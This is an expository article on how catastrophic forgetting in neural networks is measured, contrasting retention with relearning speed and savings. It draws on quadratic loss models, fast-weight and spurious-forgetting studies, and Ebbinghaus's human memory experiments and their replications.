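# Retention and Relearning Speed as Measures of Forgetting in Machine Learning

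## Forgetting in neural networks and the two ways of measuring it

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training a neural network on new material sharply worsens its performance on what it learned before. It is a central problem for continual learners, systems that keep learning as new material arrives instead of being trained only once. Researchers measure forgetting in two main ways. Retention is how well the network performs on the old material after the new training, with no refresher. Relearning speed is how little retraining the network needs to get back to its old level. A network that does badly on one measure can still do well on the other.

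Forgetting is easy to produce. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a very small language model on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1000 (which keeps only the last three digits of the sum). As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed completely. Full-scale language models forget less during the further training that developers usually give them. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 combinations of model and further training and found mostly low to moderate forgetting, well below what much of the continual learning literature suggests.

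### What a training step changes

A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes each step as two passes. In the forward pass, the system runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the right answers. In the backward pass, it works out whether increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate scales the size of these shifts.

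The optimizer is the rule that turns errors into weight changes. The simplest is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight against the current slope of the loss. Adam, a more complex and very common optimizer, also keeps running averages of recent slopes and of their squares, and uses them to scale each move. Adam therefore stores information about past training separately from the weights, which matters when measuring relearning. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training. Researchers can load a checkpoint, run a test that alters the weights, and discard the altered copy without changing the original network.

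Nothing in an ordinary training step on task B refers to task A. Write g_A and g_B for the gradients of the two tasks, meaning the lists of slopes of each task's loss, one slope per weight. An SGD step on B with learning rate η moves the weights by −η·g_B. To a first approximation, the loss on A then changes by

−η (g_A · g_B),

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive, the loss on A falls, and practice on B helps A. If they point in opposing directions, the loss on A rises, and training on B supplies no correction. (At an exact minimum for A, g_A is zero, and the harm comes instead from how steeply A's loss curves upward as the weights leave.) Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, built a method on this fact: their learner stores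 some old examples, checks the sign of the product, and alters any step that would raise the loss on an earlier task.

A network that forgets is usually large enough to hold both tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave a small network 20 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the images rotated by a different fixed angle. When they shuffled the data from all 20 together, the network reached 89% average accuracy after five passes. When they trained it on the tasks one after another, again with five passes each, it ended at 43%. The network therefore had enough capacity for all 20 tasks, but training in sequence moved it away from weights that would work for all of them. Marek and colleagues likewise eliminated the forgetting in their four-task experiment by having the model generate examples of its earlier tasks and mixing those into the new training.

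A model can run out of spare capacity, though. The same researchers trained another small model on about 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) per weight, far more than usual for its size. That model could then improve its Spanish only if its English got worse.

### The two-task protocol

The simplest experiment that yields both measures has four stages:

1. Train the network on task A until it reaches a mastery criterion, a fixed performance level at which the task counts as learned. Call the number of training steps T1.
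2. Train it on task B, with no examples of A.
3. Test it on A without any further training. This gives retention.
4. Train it on A again until it reaches the same criterion. Call the number of steps T3. This gives relearning speed.

The missing T2 is the time spent on B. In *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) trained each network on A, and then on B, until it held 90% running accuracy for five consecutive steps. Requiring several steps keeps one lucky batch from ending a phase early. Because the criterion also applies to B, T2 differs between learners, and one that masters B quickly gets less exposure to the training that damages A. An experimenter can fix T2 instead, but then some learners will know B better than others when they are tested on A. Neither choice is wrong, but a comparison of retention scores is hard to interpret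 without knowing which one the experimenter made.

Stage 4 also requires deciding whether to reset the optimizer. If Adam's running averages carry over from B, T3 reflects them as well as any information about A that remains in the weights. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) avoids this by loading only the weights from a checkpoint and starting a new optimizer for every relearning run. For the same reason, a fair comparison with T1 requires the same learning rate and batch size in both phases.

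### Retention

In the two-task case, retention is the accuracy on A after training on B. Some researchers instead report how much accuracy on A drops during training on B. With a shared mastery criterion, the two measures rank learners in nearly the same order, because every learner starts from about the same level. Without one, the rankings can differ. For example, a learner that falls from 95% to 70% has higher retention than one that falls from 75% to 65%, but also a larger drop.

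Longer sequences call for averages. Suppose there are K tasks, and let R(i, j) be the accuracy on task j right after the learner finishes task i. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define average accuracy as the mean of the final row, R(K, 1) to R(K, K), and backward transfer as

BWT = [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ [R(K, i) − R(i, i)], summed over i = 1 to K − 1.

Each term compares final accuracy on a task with accuracy just after the learner finished that task. A large negative BWT means catastrophic forgetting, and a positive BWT means that learning later tasks improved accuracy on earlier ones. In the rotated-digit experiment, the plain network scored −0.08 with one pass through each task's data and −0.40 with five. This effect of training length is one reason not to compare retention scores across studies that trained for different amounts of time.

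Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, objected that backward transfer ignores everything between a task's first mastery and the end of the sequence. They measure the fall from the best accuracy the learner ever had. After k tasks, forgetting of an earlier task j is

f(j, k) = max over l < k of R(l, j), minus R(k, j),

and average forgetting is the mean of f(j, k) over the k − 1 earlier tasks. The sign is the reverse of backward transfer: here a high number is bad. In their example, accuracy on task 1 runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 as the learner works through four tasks. Average forgetting counts a loss of 0.3 on that task, from the peak of 0.8. Backward transfer counts a loss of 0.2, from the starting 0.7. The peak-based version catches the improvement during task 2 and its later disappearance. It also has a bias that grows with the length of the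 sequence, since the maximum of many noisy test scores tends to sit above the true level.

Average accuracy can hide forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review of the field, gives the extreme example of a model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, which has the same average accuracy as a rigid model that scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Backward transfer distinguishes the two models, but it is also an average, as is accuracy within a single task. Harmon and colleagues point out that even this within-task average is misleading for factual knowledge, because remembering one president does not make up for forgetting another. They count the questions that the model answered correctly before the later training and incorrectly after it, and separately count those that went from incorrect to correct.

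Counting question by question brings in a problem of its own, which is luck. Two models that flip a coin on two-option questions know nothing, yet a comparison of them would show a quarter of the questions going from right to wrong. For questions with k options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of such lucky losses as

[(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1)] × (1 − accuracy after)

and subtract it from the raw count. The correction assumes that a model without the answer guesses evenly among the options and that its guesses before and after are independent.

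Even with these refinements, retention measures only a network's outputs. A network that no longer produces information when asked may have lost it or may still hold it. This distinction is much of the reason for measuring relearning, and it is the starting point for the experiments in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

### Relearning speed

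The simplest measure of relearning speed is T3 itself, the number of steps needed to reach the criterion again. It is useful in practice because it measures how much training relearning takes, but it depends heavily on the training settings. Marek and colleagues found that once the learning rate is low enough, the number of steps needed to reach a set loss is inversely proportional to the learning rate. Halving the rate in that range therefore doubles T3, even though the weights at the start of relearning are the same.

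Dividing by the original learning time removes much of this dependence. Two versions are common:

- the relearning ratio, T1 / T3, which Ashley and colleagues use and for which higher is better
- savings, (T1 − T3) / T1, the part of the original learning cost that the learner avoids the second time

Savings is the older of the two measures. Hermann Ebbinghaus devised it for human memory in 1885, and *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) brought it to neural networks. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2022) explains that savings is 1 if the learner still knows everything, 0.5 if relearning takes half as long as the original learning, and 0 if it takes just as long. Savings is negative if relearning takes longer.

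Savings equals 1 − T3/T1, so it contains the same information about a single run as the ratio, and two single runs always rank in the same order on both measures. Averages over several runs can rank differently, because the ratio has no upper limit and one very fast recovery can dominate its mean. Suppose learner P relearns one task in a tenth of the original time and another in the full original time. Its ratios are 10 and 1, for a mean of 5.5, and its mean savings is 0.45. Learner Q needs 40% of the original time on both tasks, which gives it a lower mean ratio than P, 2.5, but higher mean savings, 0.6.

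### What to compare relearning with

Both formulas use the network's first learning of A as the baseline, which is not always a good choice. At the start of stage 1, the network typically has random weights and no knowledge. By stage 4 it has had a lot of training, so it might learn any similar task faster, including tasks it has never seen. It might instead learn everything more slowly, because long training can reduce plasticity, a network's general ability to learn from new data. In either case, the difference between T1 and T3 reflects both memory of A and a change in how fast the network learns in general.

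The way out is to replace T1 with a different reference time, T_ref, and compute savings as (T_ref − T3) / T_ref. There are three main reference conditions:

- The model's own first learning of A. This is cheap, since the experimenter has already recorded T1, and it gives the total change in cost. It cannot separate memory of A from general changes in learning ability.
- A comparable new task, which the same model learns for the first time at the moment when it would otherwise relearn A. This cancels general changes in learning ability, provided that the new task really is as hard as A.
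- A matched model that had the same training apart from A. It learns A for the first time while the original model relearns it. The task is then identical, and any difference comes from the earlier exposure to A. The price is at least one extra training run.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. If a network has T1 = 100 and T3 = 30, its savings against its own first learning is 0.7. But if it can now learn an equally hard new task in 40 steps, its savings against that task is only 0.25, and most of what looked like memory was a general readiness to learn. Comparing with first learning can also understate retention. If T1 = 100 and T3 = 120, savings is −0.2, and the network seems to have retained nothing. But if an equally hard new task now takes it 300 steps, savings against that task is 0.6. The network has lost much of its plasticity, but the earlier training on A still helps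 it considerably.

An experimenter using a matched model must also decide what "apart from A" means. Zhou used invented facts and gave the comparison model the same names and possible answers, but not the statements linking each name to its answer. If the comparison model had seen neither the names nor the answers, the savings would have looked larger, but part of the difference would have come from familiarity with the words.

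### Two learners, two rankings

Suppose two invented learners, X and Y, both take 100 steps to reach 90% accuracy on task A. Both then train on B.

| | Accuracy on A after B | Steps to relearn A (T3) | T1 / T3 | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner X | 60% | 80 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| Learner Y | 10% | 15 | 6.7 | 0.85 |

X forgot much less than Y as measured by retention, but all the relearning measures show the reverse. Y starts its second round of training much further from the criterion but reaches it in under a fifth of the time, so the accuracy test did not detect what Y kept of task A.

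The relearning measures agree here only because both learners had the same T1. If X had originally needed 400 steps to learn A and Y only 20, savings would be 0.80 for X and 0.25 for Y, even though Y still relearns A in 15 steps and X still takes 80. For a given T3, savings is higher when T1 is larger. An operator who pays for each recovery needs only T3, but a researcher asking how much of the original learning survived also needs T1.

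Which learner is better depends on what happens after task B. A user who gets a fixed copy of the network and cannot retrain it is better off with X, because Y will remain wrong nine times out of ten. If task A keeps coming back with new training data, Y may be the better choice. Ashley and colleagues give the example of a system with too few resources to avoid forgetting, for which fast reacquisition matters most.

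The delay at which X and Y perform equally well can be estimated roughly by assuming that accuracy rises in a straight line during relearning and that the network answers one question about A per training step. X begins 30 percentage points short of the criterion and averages 15 points short over 80 steps, so it makes about 12 more errors than it would at the criterion. Y begins 80 points short and averages 40 points short over 15 steps, so it makes about 6 more. If w questions about A arrive before retraining begins, X's extra errors total 0.3w + 12 and Y's total 0.8w + 6, which are equal at w = 12. Y makes fewer errors if the delay is shorter than this, and X does if it is longer. Real learning curves are rarely straight, so the exact figure means little, but the trade-off doesn't depend on it, because retention determines how quickly extra errors accumulate before retraining and relearning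 speed affects how many occur during it.

Ashley and colleagues recommend reporting both measures rather than only one. Invented numbers can show only that the two measures can disagree. If the learner with better retention nearly always relearns faster too in real networks, an evaluator could report whichever measure is easier to obtain. Whether the recommendation holds up therefore depends on how often the two measures rank real learners differently, and on what inside the networks causes those differences.

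## Mathematical models in which retention and relearning speed come apart

A model with only two weights is enough to make the two measures disagree. Suppose a network has finished learning task A, so its weights sit at a minimum of A's loss, and training on B then moves them away. Call the displacements along a set of perpendicular directions x₁, x₂ and so on. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the curvatures, meaning how sharply A's loss bends upward in each direction. Near the minimum, the loss on A rises by about

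½ (λ₁x₁² + λ₂x₂² + …).

*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh et al., 2020) used this approximation to explain why some training settings cause more forgetting than others. A long move along a nearly flat direction can do as much harm as a short move along a steep one, and retention reflects only the total harm.

Relearning time depends on where that total lies. The slope along direction i is λᵢxᵢ, so a gradient descent step of size η subtracts ηλᵢxᵢ and leaves

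(1 − ηλᵢ) xᵢ.

Each displacement therefore shrinks at its own constant rate, and for most step sizes the steep directions recover first, as the online explainer *Why Momentum Really Works* shows. If all the damage lies along one direction, and ηλ is well below 1, getting the loss from L₀ down to a target L* takes roughly

ln(L₀ / L*) / (2ηλ)

steps. The loss at the start of relearning affects this number only through a logarithm, whereas halving the curvature doubles it. Halving the step size doubles it too, which fits the relation that Marek and colleagues found between learning rate and relearning time.

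### A worked example

In this example, the two directions have curvatures 1 and 0.01, the step size is 0.5 and the target loss is 0.005. These values are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. The first learning of A starts at displacement (2, 20), and gradient descent needs 598 steps to reach the target from there.

| Displacement after B | Loss on A | Steps to relearn A | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
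| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 4 | 0.99 |
| (0, 10) | 0.5 | 460 | 0.23 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 5 | 0.99 |

The displacements (1, 0) and (0, 10) give the same loss, but the network takes 115 times as long to relearn from (0, 10) as from (1, 0). The displacement (2, 0) gives four times that loss, the worst retention of the three, yet the network relearns from it in 5 steps, almost as fast as from (1, 0).

The values in the savings column differ because nearly all of the original 598 steps went into learning along the flat direction. Damage along the steep direction leaves that progress intact, so the network only has to relearn the steep direction, which takes few steps.

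Relearning speed depends on the optimizer as well as the weights, so these figures change when momentum is used. Momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, moves the weights along a decaying sum of past slopes. With the same step size and a momentum setting of about 0.86, which suits the flat direction best, recovery from (0, 10) takes 53 steps instead of 460. Recovery from (1, 0) gets slower because the weights overshoot the minimum, and the loss settles below the target only after 30 steps. The gap between the two recovery times shrinks from 115-fold to less than twofold, even though the starting weights are the same.

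The example also holds the curvature fixed, while in a real network it changes as the weights move. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their approximation can be arbitrarily bad for large moves, though they argue that it works well for large networks near their minima. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured two ways the approximation fails. First, the formula omits any slope that remains in A's loss when training on A stops. In small image networks that had learned A well and forgot it slowly, this slope accounted for 25 to 35% of the estimated damage early in training on B. In a network that reached only 78% accuracy on its tasks, it accounted for 57%. Second, when training on B moved the weights far within a few steps, a stored description of A's loss went out of date. Storing the curvature in 100 directions instead of 20 barely improved the predictions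 based on it.

Fixed curvature also rules out any loss of plasticity, which could slow relearning whatever the direction of the damage.

Researchers still use the formula for language models, whose weights usually move only a short way during further training. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) express forgetting as half the squared distance the weights move, times the curvature in that direction. They continued pretraining OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, using a method that steers the weights toward flatter regions. After later training on mathematics, this model forgot 31% less than one trained with the standard recipe.

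That improves retention, but it does not necessarily speed up relearning. In the quadratic model, lower curvature at a fixed step size slows the repair of any remaining damage. If the curvature had fallen equally in every direction, a developer could compensate with a larger step size, because the speed of repair depends only on the product ηλ. But if the steepest directions stayed as steep as before, a larger step size could make training unstable.

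### Narrowly wrong and confidently wrong

Accuracy adds another gap between retention and relearning speed because it records only whether an answer is right or wrong, not by how much. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) gives the example of two models that misclassify the same image. One gives the correct class a probability of 0.48 and a wrong class 0.49, while the other gives the correct class 0.05 and a wrong class 0.70. If every old example had these probabilities, both models would score 0% on the old task. A tiny change in outputs would take the first model to 100%, but the second would need a much larger change because it gives the wrong class 14 times the probability of the correct one on every example.

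Reporting the loss as well as the accuracy would distinguish these two models. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, is about 0.73 for one and 3.0 for the other. But the loss is also a total over directions, so the problem in the worked example remains. A network that gets an example only slightly wrong may need many steps to correct it if the correction lies along a flat direction, and one that is confidently wrong about every old example may recover quickly if all the errors have the same cause.

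### Old knowledge behind a blank output

In the extreme case, a learner's output shows nothing of what it learned, yet it relearns faster than it learned the first time. *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning* (Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr, 2006) presents a model of such a learner, which describes how people adapt their reaching movements when a robot arm pushes their hand sideways. The model's output is the sum of two numbers, a slow state and a fast state. After each trial, each state keeps a fixed fraction of its value and adds a fixed fraction of the error. In the version that best fitted data from 14 people, the slow state keeps 99.2% of its value and adds 2% of the error, while the fast state keeps 59% and adds 21%.

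Suppose the learner masters one force and then practises against the opposite force until its output is back to zero. The slow state is still positive, say 0.3, and the fast state cancels it at −0.3. The original force then returns, with a target output of 1. The output reaches 0.35 after one trial and 0.54 after three, compared with 0.23 and 0.36 during original learning. Relearning is faster because the fast state quickly loses its negative value, while the slow state starts at 0.3 instead of zero. A model with a single state cannot produce this faster relearning, because an output of zero would mean that the state is also zero, and relearning would repeat the original learning exactly.

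The two-state model also predicts that the old response will partly return without practice if errors stay at zero, because the fast state fades sooner than the slow one. Smith and colleagues tested this by having the robot hold sideways errors close to zero. The first force pattern that participants had learned reappeared within 10 to 20 trials and then slowly faded.

Neural networks can have many more such hidden states. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) gave every connection in a small network a slow weight and a fast weight that decays toward zero. The effective weight was the sum of the two. They taught the network 100 random pairs of 10-bit patterns in 1,300 sweeps through the set. By the end, the errors were tiny and the fast weights had decayed almost to zero, leaving all the knowledge in the slow weights. The network then learned 5 new random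 pairs in 400 sweeps, without practicing the old ones, and its performance on the old pairs got worse.

Next, Hinton and Plaut retrained the network on 50 of the 100 old pairs. Early in retraining, performance on the other 50 improved almost as much as on the retrained 50. The result was similar when they retrained on only 10 pairs and tested the other 90. Because the pairs were random, the network could not have learned a rule from the 10 that applied to the 90.

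They explain the effect using an example with two weights. The weight settings that satisfy each old pair form a line, and the original solution is the point where the lines for two pairs cross. New learning moves the weights to some other point around the crossing. Retraining on one pair then moves them straight toward that pair's line, which also brings them closer to the other line from more than half of the possible starting points.

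The size of the effect depends on c, the average cosine of the angle between the directions in which two pairs push the weights. After retraining on m pairs, the first improvement in a pair outside the retraining set, relative to one inside it, is

mc / [1 + (m − 1)c].

For a simple network with random inputs of 0 and 1, Hinton and Plaut calculated c = 0.25. The ratio is 0.94 with 50 retrained pairs and still 0.77 with 10. The benefit shrinks as retraining goes on, because the easy improvement toward the shared solution comes first.

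In their network, the fast weights made the recovery temporary. During retraining, they cancelled the changes that learning the 5 new pairs had made to the slow weights. As the fast weights decayed, the network could recall the new pairs again. The analysis also applies to an ordinary network with one weight per connection, but there, recovering the old pairs permanently disturbs the new ones.

The experiment suggests testing for surviving knowledge by retraining the network on some items of A and measuring its improvement on the others. This is stricter than timing relearning on the whole of A, because some of the improvement on practised items may be fresh learning. When the items are random, any improvement on those the network did not practise has to come from what was left in the weights.

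A lack of improvement on unpractised items is harder to interpret, because the effect of relearning on them depends on how the forgetting happened. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, Stone and Jupp (2008) analysed linear networks that had learned two sets of associations and partly lost both. Earlier work had proved that if the weights drift in random directions, relearning one set helps the other. Stone and Jupp proved that if the weights instead shrink toward zero, relearning one set makes performance on the other worse on average. A network could therefore show no improvement on unpractised items even though its weights were only a scaled-down copy of the original solution.

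### Forgetting that partly reverses without the old data

Hinton and Plaut's network needed practice on some old material to recover the rest. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case where training only on new facts first suppresses old facts and then brings many of them back. They treat this as spurious forgetting, in which performance drops but the knowledge is still stored and can be recovered.

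Their simplest model links a key, which stands for the subject of a fact, to a value, which is the answer. Each key has the form

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e,

where μ is the same for every fact, e is a random part specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. A first weight matrix turns the key into a hidden state. A normalization step then rescales the hidden state to a fixed length, and a second matrix turns the result into probabilities over 32 possible answers.

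The researchers split the answers into two groups of 16. They trained the model on two sets of 128 facts together, set A with answers from one group and set B with answers from the other. Once the model recalled at least 99% of both sets, they trained it on 128 new facts whose answers all came from B's group.

Accuracy on A collapses first, to 17%. A training step on a new fact changes the hidden state of every other fact in proportion to the overlap between their keys, which is about α for any pair. At the start, the model spreads its guesses about the new facts over both halves of the answers, while all the correct answers lie in one half. The corrections therefore have a large common part. If δ is the average error signal of the new facts, every old hidden state moves at a rate of about

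−α δ.

The model's predictions for all the old facts shift together toward the wrong half of the answers, but the ranking within the correct half is mostly preserved. At the lowest point, the model is wrong about most of A, yet for 93% of the facts in A it still ranks the correct answer first among the 16 answers in A's half. Nearly all of its errors therefore come from the shared shift.

The recovery comes from normalization. Because the hidden state has a fixed length, a larger shared shift leaves less room for the part that is specific to each fact. Early on this helps the new facts, whose specific parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new answers one by one, the shift drowns them out as well, so gradient descent starts to withdraw it. Let s be the size of the shift and σ the size of the specific part. The shift grows when

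σγ_shared − sγ_specific

is positive and shrinks when it is negative. Here γ_shared measures how much the shared direction favours the correct answers to the new facts over the model's current guesses, and γ_specific measures the same for the specific parts. The shared direction can select the right half but cannot choose within it, so γ_shared soon falls close to zero. γ_specific starts out negative, and the shift peaks when it turns positive.

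This takes a while because the common part of the errors enters every hidden state with weight α = 0.5, whereas the error of a single new fact enters its own state with a weight of only 1/128. When the shift does shrink, it shrinks for both old and new facts, and accuracy on A rises back to about 55% without any training on A.

Recovery stops there partly because the force that removes the shift weakens as the model finishes learning the new facts, and partly because the second weight matrix keeps some of its bias toward the new answers. Freezing that matrix raised the recovered accuracy from 56% to 61%.

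The old facts then erode slowly, because each new fact also makes small changes to their hidden states. These changes differ from one old fact to the next, and nothing in the training reverses them. They are partly systematic. When the model gets a fact from A wrong, it gives the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as that of a random new fact.

Palit and colleagues then took the ingredients away one at a time:

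- With less shared structure in the keys, the collapse slowed until only gradual forgetting was left.
- With new answers from both halves of the vocabulary, the old states still moved together, but the push toward either half was ten times weaker, and again only gradual forgetting remained.
- Without normalization, accuracy on A collapsed and never came back.

The same pattern appeared in transformers. The researchers trained an 8-layer transformer on invented biographies and then on 500 new people whose answers overlapped with only one of the two original sets. At the lowest point, the model recalled 12% of the facts in the other set, but for 86% of them the correct answer still ranked first within its own half of the answers. When the researchers subtracted the average change in the old facts' output scores, the collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline.

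Measured retention depends on when the test takes place. Across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, retention reached its lowest point between step 34 and step 100, always when the model had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts. In a transformer with the more usual layer design, accuracy on the old facts was 53% at step 30, later rose to 93% and finally fell to 75%.

The evidence from a pretrained language model is more mixed. Palit and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B on 422 facts from a standard test set, of which it recalled 87%, then trained it on new facts with different answers. When the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, recall of the old facts fell to 28% and then recovered to 38% by step 400. When the new facts were about real products and their makers, recall fell to 55% by step 400 and never recovered. Their explanation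 is that a product's name hints at its maker, so the shared shift stays useful and training never removes it. They acknowledge that the two sets of new facts differ in other ways and that they studied only one pretrained model.

In both cases the model still held much of the old knowledge. Removing the strongest single direction from the change in each weight matrix raised recall at step 400 from 38% to 70% with the invented people, and from 55% to 79% with the real products. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also erased some of the new facts, but it preserved more old facts than ordinary training did at the same level of new learning.

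Palit and colleagues did not measure how quickly the old facts are relearned, so any conclusion about relearning speed is an inference. In their simplest model, when accuracy on A is at its lowest, deleting the shared part of the weight change raises it from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, accuracy has recovered to 55%, but the same deletion raises it only to 91%, because erosion has damaged some facts individually. Retraining on A should reverse a shared shift quickly, since the errors on all the old facts push the weights in the same direction, while individual damage has to be repaired fact by fact. If that is right, a copy of the network from the lowest point could return to 99% accuracy on A sooner than the later copy, even though it retains less than a third as much.

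An experiment with replay, which mixes old examples into new training, gives this some indirect support. Adding 16 of the 128 old facts to the training batches raised the lowest accuracy on the old facts that were never replayed from 17% to 50%. By the end of training, the benefit was much smaller, with accuracy on those facts at 62% with replay and 54% without. Replaying a few old facts thus counteracted the shared shift but did little to prevent the erosion.

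Luo and colleagues measured how long networks that had lost part of an artificial grammar took to relearn it. Networks that had trained longer on the new material took longer to relearn, and relearning time began to rise while a representation probe, which tests what can be read from a network's internal activity, still detected the old rules almost perfectly.

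## Experiments on human memory and on the small networks of 1989

Psychologists measured relearning in people for about a century before anyone measured it in neural networks, and they ran into many of the same difficulties. In *Memory* (1885), Ebbinghaus describes 163 tests he ran on himself in 1879 and 1880. In a typical test, he learned eight rows of 13 nonsense syllables, waited between 20 minutes and 31 days, and then relearned them. He counted a row as learned or relearned once he had recited it twice without a mistake. He chose nonsense syllables because the verses he had tried earlier varied too much in the meanings they called up.

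He calculated savings from the learning times. Two recitations of all eight rows took about 85 seconds however well he knew them, so he subtracted 85 seconds from the original time before dividing by it. Without this adjustment, even a perfect memory would have scored below 100%.

Ebbinghaus learned more slowly in the evening than in the morning, and the number of seconds he saved by relearning was also greatest in the evening. Dividing the seconds saved by the original learning time mattered because the ratio was nearly the same at all three times of day when he worked.

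In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment with Dros as the only subject. He spent about 70 hours learning and relearning 69 lists of eight rows. He recorded the time and the number of repetitions each list took, so savings can be calculated from either.

| Delay | Ebbinghaus's savings, by time | Replication, by time | Replication, by repetitions |
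|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 1 hour | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 9 hours | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 1 day | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 2 days | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 6 days | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 31 days | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

In both experiments most of the loss came early. After an hour, Ebbinghaus had to redo more than half of the original work, but after a month he still saved about a fifth of it.

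The replication's last figure is low compared with those from an earlier German replication, whose two subjects had savings of 0.20 and 0.26 after 31 days. The baseline explains part of the difference. Dros's learning time for a new list rose by about 2.7 seconds a day over the experiment, perhaps from fatigue or from interference by earlier lists. He had to learn all the 31-day lists near the start, when he was fastest, and relearn them when he was slower. Correcting for this raises savings to 0.137. First learning can therefore be a misleading baseline for a person, as it can for a network.

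### How savings relates to recall

Dros also tested his recall at the start of each relearning session by reading a row once, trying to recite it, and recording the attempt. The share of syllables he got right fell much less steeply with delay than savings did, and for the last three syllables of a row it hardly fell at all. Because he had just read the row, the test measured new learning as well as retention. The ends of a row were easy to pick up in a single reading, whether or not he remembered them.

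Savings is also a poor measure of forgetting when the material is very easy. Murre and Dros imagine a person who can learn a row in one reading but always forgets it within ten minutes. A recall test would detect the forgetting, but relearning speed would not, because the person would need one reading whether ten minutes or a year had passed. Murre and Dros describe this as perfect savings, while the usual formula would give zero, and neither score shows how much the person has forgotten.

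When learning takes longer, there is an argument that savings measures memory directly. Murre and Chessa assume that the strength of a memory grows in proportion to study time, at some rate ν. First learning then builds a strength of νT1. If a fraction f of it survives the delay, relearning has to supply the rest:

νT3 = νT1 (1 − f), and therefore (T1 − T3) / T1 = f.

Savings equals the surviving fraction, whatever the learning rate and whatever the criterion.

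Another of Ebbinghaus's experiments supports the assumption, at least for him. He read sets of six 16-syllable rows between 8 and 64 times on one day and learned them to criterion the next. A set took 1,270 seconds to learn if he had never read it, 1,167 seconds after 8 readings, and 454 seconds after 64. Each reading lasted about 40 seconds and saved roughly 13 seconds the next day, and later readings did not clearly save less than earlier ones. Murre and Chessa predicted all these times from his savings at one day, without fitting anything to the times themselves, and accounted for 99.75% of the variation.

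Gradient descent does not satisfy this assumption, because it repairs damage faster along steep directions than along flat ones. A network with savings of 0.5 needs half the retraining, but it may not have kept half of its memory.

Psychologists largely gave up the savings method during the twentieth century, and Murre and Chessa list three reasons. First, people keep getting better at learning nonsense syllables for a long time, which looks like savings even if they remember nothing. Second, scores are unreliable when the criterion is a perfect recitation, because a single slip adds a whole repetition. Third, savings of different sizes can't be compared if memory strength does not grow steadily with study. Long practice before the experiment helps with the first problem, and Dros worked through 33 practice lists. A lower criterion, such as 50% or 80% correct, helps with the second.

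### Savings for pairs that people did not recognize

Savings in relearning a whole list do not prove that a person retains anything beyond what they can recall, since some of the time saved may come from syllables they still remember. In the 1970s, the psychologist Thomas Nelson avoided this problem by looking only at the items people had forgotten.

People in Nelson's experiments learned pairs made of a number and a noun. At a later session they saw each number and tried to recall its noun. Nelson then split the pairs they had missed into two groups. He left one group unchanged and shuffled the other, so that each forgotten number went with a different forgotten noun. Everyone studied both groups, and he measured savings as the advantage of the unchanged pairs over the shuffled ones. Because all the numbers and nouns came from the original list, familiarity with them could not explain an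 advantage. In 1978 Nelson found savings even for pairs that people could neither recall nor recognize.

Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, saw a possible bias in Nelson's result. His subjects had learned the pairs by practising recall, and he also measured savings by recall. People do better on the kind of test they have prepared for, so the recognition test was at a disadvantage. Groninger and Groninger instead had 35 students learn 20 pairs by picking the right noun from five options. A correct answer did not count if the student called it a guess.

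The students came back two, three or four weeks later. They took the recall test twice, in case they remembered a noun the second time that they had missed the first. For the recognition test, they matched a list of all 20 numbers to a list of all 20 nouns, so that the test wouldn't give them extra practice by showing them a correct pair. They recalled fewer than 20% of the pairs and failed to recognize most of the rest.

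They then studied old and shuffled pairs once each. When the experimenters showed a number and gave them eight seconds to answer, the results were:

| Before relearning | Old pairs recalled after one study trial | New pairings recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Neither recalled nor recognized | 38.3% | 25.3% |
| Recognized but not recalled | 60.0% | 27.3% |

The 13-percentage-point advantage in the first row is savings for pairs that had failed both tests. It is based on about 250 pairs of each kind. The second row has only about 40 of each, so the larger advantage there is less certain. The first-row advantage fell to 7 points when the students had unlimited time to answer, but was 12 points when they took a recognition test instead.

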